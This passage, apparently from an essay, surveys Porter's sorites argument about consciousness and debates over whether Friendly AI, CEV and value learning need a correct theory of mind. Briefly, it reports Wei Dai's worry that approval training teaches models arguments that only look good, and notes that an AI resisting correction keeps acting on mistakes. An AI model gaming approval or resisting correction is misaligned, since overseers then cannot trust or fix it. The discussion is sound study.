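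An exact threshold doesn't answer Porter's complaint about arbitrariness, because someone still has to explain why it is 200 molecules and what counts as a link. But physics also contains exact constants that nobody can explain, so an unexplained threshold weakens a theory without refuting it.

Another participant asked about integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's proposal that a quantity called phi measures how much consciousness a system has. Porter thought phi was still too inexact, because the theory describes systems coarsely and doesn't settle their microscopic boundaries.

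The last main reply was about those boundaries. Porter held that if a person is a physical thing, then every particle either is part of that person or isn't. The commenter who had proposed the islands asked why several boundaries couldn't all contain the same experience, since including the table in front of someone in the system, or leaving it out, doesn't change what that person feels. Porter answered that an exact law would then have to lead from one physical state to many possible observers and back to one experience, and he didn't see how it could.

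The commenter's suggestion works for identifying which experiences are present in a room, but less well for counting the people having them, since a brain and the same brain minus one atom would both qualify. Porter was confident that there must be one exact boundary because he thought an experience was a single whole. A plank, by contrast, has no exact edge, since electrons are always drifting off it. But an experience may be a single whole even if the matter that produces it is not. Porter's argument requires the experience and the matter to be the same thing, and he introduced monads for that purpose.

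### Borderline consciousness in philosophy

Porter wrote that he had never seen the sorites argument in the philosophical literature, but the philosopher Michael Antony had already published a similar argument in 2006. Antony argued that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correct in being so, then common versions of functionalism, the identity theory and dualism are false, because they tie consciousness to complex physical or functional properties. Jonathan Simon later argued that there can be no borderline cases of consciousness.

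Eric Schwitzgebel defends the opposite view, that in some cases it is indeterminate whether something is conscious. He considers this the least bad of four possibilities. The others are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp line somewhere along what looks like a continuum. People object that they can't imagine a borderline experience. Schwitzgebel replies that this asks too much, because imagining what such a state is like means imagining a definite experience. Porter appeals to experience always seeming definite, but if Schwitzgebel is right, this is weak evidence, since nobody could notice an exception through introspection.

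Michael Tye looks for a position between these. He separates vagueness in what an experience represents from vagueness in whether there is an experience. Someone looking through blurry glasses definitely has an experience, even though its contents are indefinite. This distinction helps Porter answer the commenters who cited the fuzziness of their own experience. Tye also argues that a state must have a further property, consciousness*, to be conscious. What the state represents gives it its particular character, such as the look of red. The reviewer of his book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found it hard to see why this view escapes Tye's own objections to orthodox physicalism.

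In a 2025 journal article, Mogensen uses vague boundaries against the fading qualia argument. He assumes that consciousness has borderline cases and that the brain activity behind it is holistic in a certain way, and shows how someone who accepts both can resist Chalmers's conclusion. Vagueness plausibly helps because the surgeon's patient could pass through stages at which there is no fact about whether they feel anything. Experience then wouldn't have to vanish at a single neuron, or fade while the patient insists that it hasn't. Porter can't use this defense, because his argument depends on there being no such stages. Both philosophers doubt that the right causal structure is enough for consciousness, but they disagree about whether consciousness can have borderline cases.

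### The same problem for entanglement

Porter had hoped that quantum entanglement would supply the exact boundaries that neurons lack. In a comment on Porter's *A research agenda for the final year* (2026), a reader called green_leaf asked why the differences between states of entangled electrons should be any more objective than those between functional states. Porter called the question valid and conceded a good deal.

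If a single wavefunction describes the whole universe, everything is entangled with everything else. All electrons are entangled with one another, for instance, which keeps those in an atom in their separate orbitals. A chemist who writes down a state for the few electrons in one molecule leaves out their entanglement with the rest, and Porter admitted that there is no special reason to consider such truncated states objective. He concluded that "wavefunctionalism" has a sorites problem too. This is a particular problem for his 2012 proposal that a self is a tensor factor, because the universe may be the only thing with a complete state of its own on this picture.

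He saw two possible solutions. Physics might sometimes produce small regions that are completely disentangled from their surroundings for a while, which would give them natural boundaries. Otherwise, he would change what counts as physically real. He started from a model associated with the physicist James Hartle, which combines a wavefunction of the universe with a set of observables. These are quantities such as the strength of a field at a particular place and time. Their possible values make up possible histories, and if the histories don't interfere with one another, the wavefunction gives each a probability.

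Porter proposed treating the observables as the real things and choosing ones that belong to extended objects. A Wilson loop, for example, is a quantity defined around an entire closed loop, not at each point along it. An experience might correspond to something like this, spread out in space but not assembled from smaller pieces. He wrote that causal structure would still matter, but that it would not be enough to produce a particular conscious state unless it was made of the right things.

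As far as Porter knew, nobody had investigated this version of the model. The physicists Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent had pointed out that a vast number of sets of observables satisfy the model's conditions, so he needs an extra rule to select one. He suggested a few, such as requiring every history to be equally probable. Without independent evidence for one of these rules, the choice looks as arbitrary as counting a cell with ten receptors and excluding one with nine, and the sorites argument gives no reason to prefer entangled electrons to neurons as the basis of consciousness.

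## Whether Friendly AI depends on the answer

Someone building an AI may not care what consciousness is, as long as the AI doesn't cause a disaster. A commenter on *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* imagined having a wonderful new design made of computation, sensors and actuators, and worrying only about practical safety, such as whether the world might suddenly turn into paperclips. The commenter asked at what point such a builder would need to think about Porter's questions.

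Porter replied that the AI could hardly be an ethical agent if it didn't know who was conscious. The builder had asked for something more modest than that. An elevator door reopens for a child or a suitcase without telling them apart, and an AI could perhaps avoid some kinds of harm in the same way. But the Singularity Institute wanted an AI that would act for humanity over the whole future, and such an AI has to decide whose interests count.

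Another commenter argued from human preferences. All else being equal, this person would rather have a universe full of conscious beings than one full of paperclips, so an AI that couldn't work out what consciousness is might fail to give people what they want. It might, for example, fill a planet with machines that write songs and throw parties but feel nothing. Someone objected that an AI could recognize consciousness without knowing what it feels like. The reply was that the AI would still have to recognize consciousness correctly, and that an AI irreversibly committed to a false theory would not. This is the weaker of Porter's two claims, and it doesn't depend on his physics.

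Some readers thought the AI itself didn't need to be conscious. One said that a mechanical eye that does what eyes do is still an eye, and that an AI with all the outward functions of consciousness would be a success. Another would choose a computer that was "successfully kind" over a well-meaning human who misjudged the consequences. Porter could accept both points, because he wanted the AI to know which beings are conscious, whether or not it was one of them.

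### Recognizing who is conscious

People seem to make that judgment easily. A commenter pointed out that we do it with our ordinary senses, except in disputed cases such as animals, the unborn and the brain-dead. Porter thought people do it by noticing that others resemble them and assuming that the resemblance extends to inner states. An AI could do something similar by comparing each new creature with a designated model human.

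Porter didn't think this would be enough, because the disputed cases need a better method. He also expected an AI to want its list of beings worth caring about to fit its other beliefs about the world. That would lead it to take a position in the philosophy of mind, which might be wrong.

The commenter couldn't see how this differed from getting an AI to recognize a teacup. Nobody knows how people recognize teacups, which is why it was hard to build machines that could. Introspection hadn't helped machine vision, so the commenter saw no reason it should help with recognizing people. Later progress supports the commenter on this point, since machine vision improved enormously through training on examples, without anyone first producing a theory of what makes something a teacup.

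But that kind of training needs examples that people can label. People agree about nearly all teacups, and trying to drink from one quickly reveals a mistake. No similar test can settle their disagreements about whether a fish or an emulated brain can suffer. The comparison therefore works only for the easy cases, which are not the ones Porter was worried about.

Another commenter doubted that people are much good at recognizing consciousness. We rarely overlook a conscious being, the commenter argued, but only because we see minds nearly everywhere, including in ghosts and in the dark. The commenter thought that empathy makes us ethical, and that an unconscious AI following a list of rules would be a brittle substitute. A reader with similar views proposed growing brain tissue on chips and wiring it for compassion, to make "a bodhisattva in a box". A compassionate AI might well treat people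 better, but compassion doesn't settle which beings are conscious, since compassionate people still disagree about fish.

### Letting philosophers decide

An AI might avoid the question by deferring to people who study it. One commenter asked whether Porter thought that computers couldn't accurately model what philosophers of mind say. If an AI can predict what the philosophers will conclude, or listen to them, it can follow their conclusions. The designers then wouldn't need to choose a theory of consciousness, though they would need to trust that the philosophers would eventually find the right one.

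A commenter raised a problem with using CEV for this. An AI following CEV has to decide what counts as knowing more. If it is certain that consciousness isn't real in any fundamental sense, it might treat the philosophers' belief in consciousness as an error and work out what they would want without it. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had talked about correcting people's false beliefs before extrapolating their wishes. That correction would help the thirsty man at the contaminated well, but it could also remove a philosopher's belief that pain is real.

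The designers could forbid the AI to change anyone's philosophical beliefs, but then it would preserve any mistakes in them. Another commenter warned that humans' philosophical conclusions might be disastrously wrong, and suggested that allowing consciousness to exist might itself turn out to be wrong. If the AI defers to humans, the designers therefore face a hard choice about which beliefs it may correct.

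If real philosophers are too slow, an AI could simulate them. A reader who rejected Porter's view of qualia argued that this plan would be unaffected even if the view were true. Any lack of feeling in the simulations would matter only if experience depended on biology and also affected behavior, and in that case, the reader argued, a computer couldn't simulate human behavior well. If the simulations did behave like people, their answers would be just as useful, and it would be better if they felt nothing, because researchers could then run them without ethical qualms.

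Porter's view falls between these alternatives. He thought that experience affects behavior but that an unconscious program could imitate its effects, so he had no reason in principle to distrust the answers. The supposed ethical advantage is less certain. If computationalism is true, running simulated philosophers for centuries means creating people and keeping them at work all that time. Researchers would therefore need to know whether simulations are conscious before they could ethically use them to answer that question.

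### Why Porter rejected outsourcing

Porter called outsourcing the work to simulated humans "wildly impractical" and thought it distracted real people from the problem. He wrote that a congress of simulated philosophers might settle the nature of consciousness after 500 subjective years, and that a message from an alien civilization that had already solved it might too, but he didn't think anyone could rely on either.

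In an earlier post, Porter had reduced the plan to a mock line of code in which one function makes a causal model of a researcher and another queries the model for a solution to Friendly AI. Nobody knew how to write either function. He expected that nonhuman AI would most likely exist before anyone had the hardware and neuroscience to emulate a whole human brain.

Porter wanted researchers to work on values directly, and he illustrated the approach with *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that biologists have studied closely. To build an AI friendly to these worms, researchers would first work out how the worm makes decisions, then choose a way to combine the interests of many worms, and finally build the AI. Porter accepted that humans are far more difficult and raise new kinds of problems, but he saw no fundamental reason to leave this work to uploads.

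A defender of outsourcing answered that nobody would have to scan a brain. In a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano, people give an AI a long string of bits produced by a human and ask which program most probably generated it. Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs higher probability, so the answer would tend to be the shortest program that prints the string. The hope was that this program would work rather like an upload. The defender admitted that separating the human from the rest of the world would be difficult, but thought clever tricks could solve such problems.

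The defender also said that anybody's only viable approach was to the indirect problem, and asked Porter to tell them if he found one for the direct problem. This seems a fair challenge. Porter was right that the uploads didn't exist, but his alternative began with explaining how people make decisions, which neuroscience was nowhere near doing.

### Whether philosophy has a method

One of Porter's critics shared his distrust of handing an AI a question its designers couldn't answer. This was probably Yudkowsky, since another participant asked how much of the critic's optimism came from "your work on meta-ethics". The critic argued that philosophical problems differ from long calculations. Anyone can write down a procedure for factoring a large number, but running it takes a long time. Nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer about free will, and someone who did could probably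 carry it out with little computing power. To illustrate this, the critic asked readers to imagine being told about a program that needed a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

The same commenter was more worried about keeping an AI Friendly while it rewrites itself. Even if each rewrite had an independent 99 percent chance of leaving the goals intact, they would have only about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of surviving 100 rewrites. Solving this problem wouldn't answer Porter's argument, because a design that preserves its goals perfectly will also preserve a mistaken rule about who can suffer, if the rule is part of the goals.

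Another participant asked how likely it was that a single procedure could solve all philosophical problems. They couldn't see how anyone would solve enough of them without one before somebody built a general AI. Each step forward seemed mainly to reveal more problems, and there was no good way to verify that it was progress.

The commenter who was probably Yudkowsky put the chances at "very low, of course", but added that science had turned out to have one procedure for all empirical questions, at least as it looks to nonscientists. Problems also tend to look more complicated than their solutions, so many confusions might have only a few causes. The participant then proposed comparing the rate at which people clear up their current confusions with the rate at which new ones appear, and projecting forward. The result depends heavily on whether Yudkowsky's work on ethics counts as progress,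 which the two had already disagreed about.

Porter's candidate for a general method was phenomenology. Someone in a related discussion gave a warning about philosophers that applies equally to phenomenologists. If a team had only one philosopher, they said, nobody else would catch that person's mistakes, and no longer feeling confused is poor evidence of having solved a problem.

The question came up again in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), a post by Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory and wanted future AIs to be good at philosophy. Dai feared that a language model might learn to reason well from its training data and then lose the habit when developers trained it on human approval, because people often can't tell good arguments from ones that only look good and would approve of both equally. A commenter thought this was less serious, since an AI that sincerely tried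 to "maximize ethical goodness" would work to improve its philosophy and keep its options open in the meantime. That may be right, but only if the AI notices that its philosophy needs improving.

In the same thread, Porter looked back on his 2012 essay. He had worried about theories that designers might build into an AI, but deep learning had won out, and he called it an even more pragmatist and positivist approach. He said people now had AI colleagues with superhuman breadth of knowledge and inner workings that nobody understood. His weaker claim would therefore apply differently, since developers rarely write a theory of mind into a model's code but could still train one into it without noticing.

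### The 2026 agenda

In February 2026, Porter returned to the subject with *A research agenda for the final year*. He supposed that humanity would lose control to AI by the end of the year and asked what he should work on. As in 2012, he wanted to find the true ontology and the true morality, but he now also asked what form each takes inside an AI.

Porter made the addition because of the way companies now make AI. Even a correct theory would be useless if nobody knew how to impart it to a frontier model, so he wanted to find out what in such a model's architecture corresponds to its ontology and decision process. He also doubted that ethics covers everything people care about. A saint lives by moral standards, an artist by aesthetic ones and a scholar by standards of knowledge, and he suspected that a good theory of human decisions would need all three.

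At the end of April, Porter sketched an answer in which the world consists of interacting monads, and only those with the right intricate inner structure are conscious. The ultimate value system would combine the preferences of all the conscious monads with how good or bad their experiences feel, as in pleasure and pain. He left the method of combining them to something like CEV.

In this scheme, the theory of consciousness determines who counts. Suppose for simplicity that a plan's value is the sum of its effects on all conscious beings. A plan that gives 1,000 humans one unit of pleasure each, and takes one unit from each of a million emulated humans, scores +1,000 if emulations feel nothing. If they feel what humans feel, it scores −999,000. Porter allowed that readers could substitute a more conventional theory for the monads, but the AI would then sometimes choose the opposite plan.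 His value system is therefore as vulnerable to a false theory of mind as the one he criticized in 2012.

Porter suggested that training an AI on an exactly specified world and value system might be easier than having it absorb values as models do today. He compared it to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learning the rules of a game and the conditions for winning. But a training program can use the rules of Go to determine who has won, and it has no similar way to determine whether a being is in pain. Porter wanted the AI to be able to test the theory critically rather than believe it dogmatically, but he said he needed to think further about how to do this.

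He had little time for the project after that. In *Final research agenda #3* (2026), Porter reported that he had eventually resorted to "using the AI to do my alignment homework". The resulting AI-written papers explore ideas like CEV in simple imaginary worlds, each with its own laws connecting matter and experience. He had not read them closely enough to assess them in detail. The AI he credited as the main author wrote that the work had yet to turn its mathematics into something that could constrain a real artificial agent under uncertainty.

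Porter wondered how far such a program would get with as much effort as had gone into finding a counterexample for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Mathematicians can check a counterexample line by line, but as Porter acknowledged, human overseers would have to decide whether they agreed with their AIs' answers about values. He had once called outsourcing impractical because the machines didn't exist. They now exist, and the remaining difficulty is that people may not recognize a right answer, as his critic pointed out in 2012.

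### Safety without the right philosophy

One commenter rejected the agenda's premise, arguing that researchers needn't solve ontology and ethics if they can design an AI that is safe even though their understanding of both is wrong and keeps changing. Asked for an example, the commenter mentioned corrigibility (an AI letting people correct it or shut it down) and Michael Cohen's work on "unambitious" versions of AIXI. Another example was research on natural abstractions, which are concepts that very different minds might all find useful. This research deals with what happens to an AI's goals when its picture of the world changes.

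Corrigibility is probably the best answer to Porter. If people discover that they have the wrong theory of consciousness, they can change a corrigible AI's instructions, whereas an AI that resists correction may keep acting on the mistake. But people may never discover the error, or may discover it only after the AI has done something irreversible.

Another commenter thought that writing ethics into an AI at the outset was as misguided as programming quantum mechanics into it. A superintelligent AI should learn what people care about, and the designers' job is to make it care about the same things. Much of the difficulty would be the same if the AI had to care about what aliens or chimpanzees want, and perhaps half or more of it would remain if the goal were just to make as many diamonds as possible. But many people care about whatever can suffer. An AI that learns this still has to find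 out what can suffer, so it has to answer Porter's question itself.

A reader asked why understanding ethics requires analyzing consciousness. Porter answered that moral feelings are states of consciousness and moral judgments are acts of consciousness, and that without them nobody would believe in right and wrong. He concluded that people must solve the problems of consciousness "in order to really know what we're doing", which is a higher standard than avoiding disaster.

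In the bluntest reply, one participant called Porter's plan "approximately hopeless" on a one-year deadline and told him to take up lobbying instead, which they considered "merely very unlikely to work". A second preferred the research because a year of it would probably produce ideas to build on later. A third pointed out that a year of lobbying would at least improve people's lobbying skills.

Porter saw this as a choice between two miracles, a political one that halted the AI race worldwide and a scientific one that solved the safety problems in time. He didn't know which was more likely, but found the scientific one "more thinkable", partly because he knew that world better. This explains his choice but does little to justify it. A critic objected that even if a disaster was realistic that year, that didn't make it the right year to plan around, and Porter replied that the critic was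 probably right.

Michael Johnson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute, has separately claimed that lacking a theory of consciousness is itself an existential risk. Porter was concerned with what a powerful AI would do with a false theory, but people could make a similar mistake themselves. If they gradually replaced themselves with uploads that behaved normally and felt nothing, they might end human experience while believing they had made it immortal. A halt to AI development would give them more time to avoid this mistake, but they would still need a way to tell whether the uploads felt anything.
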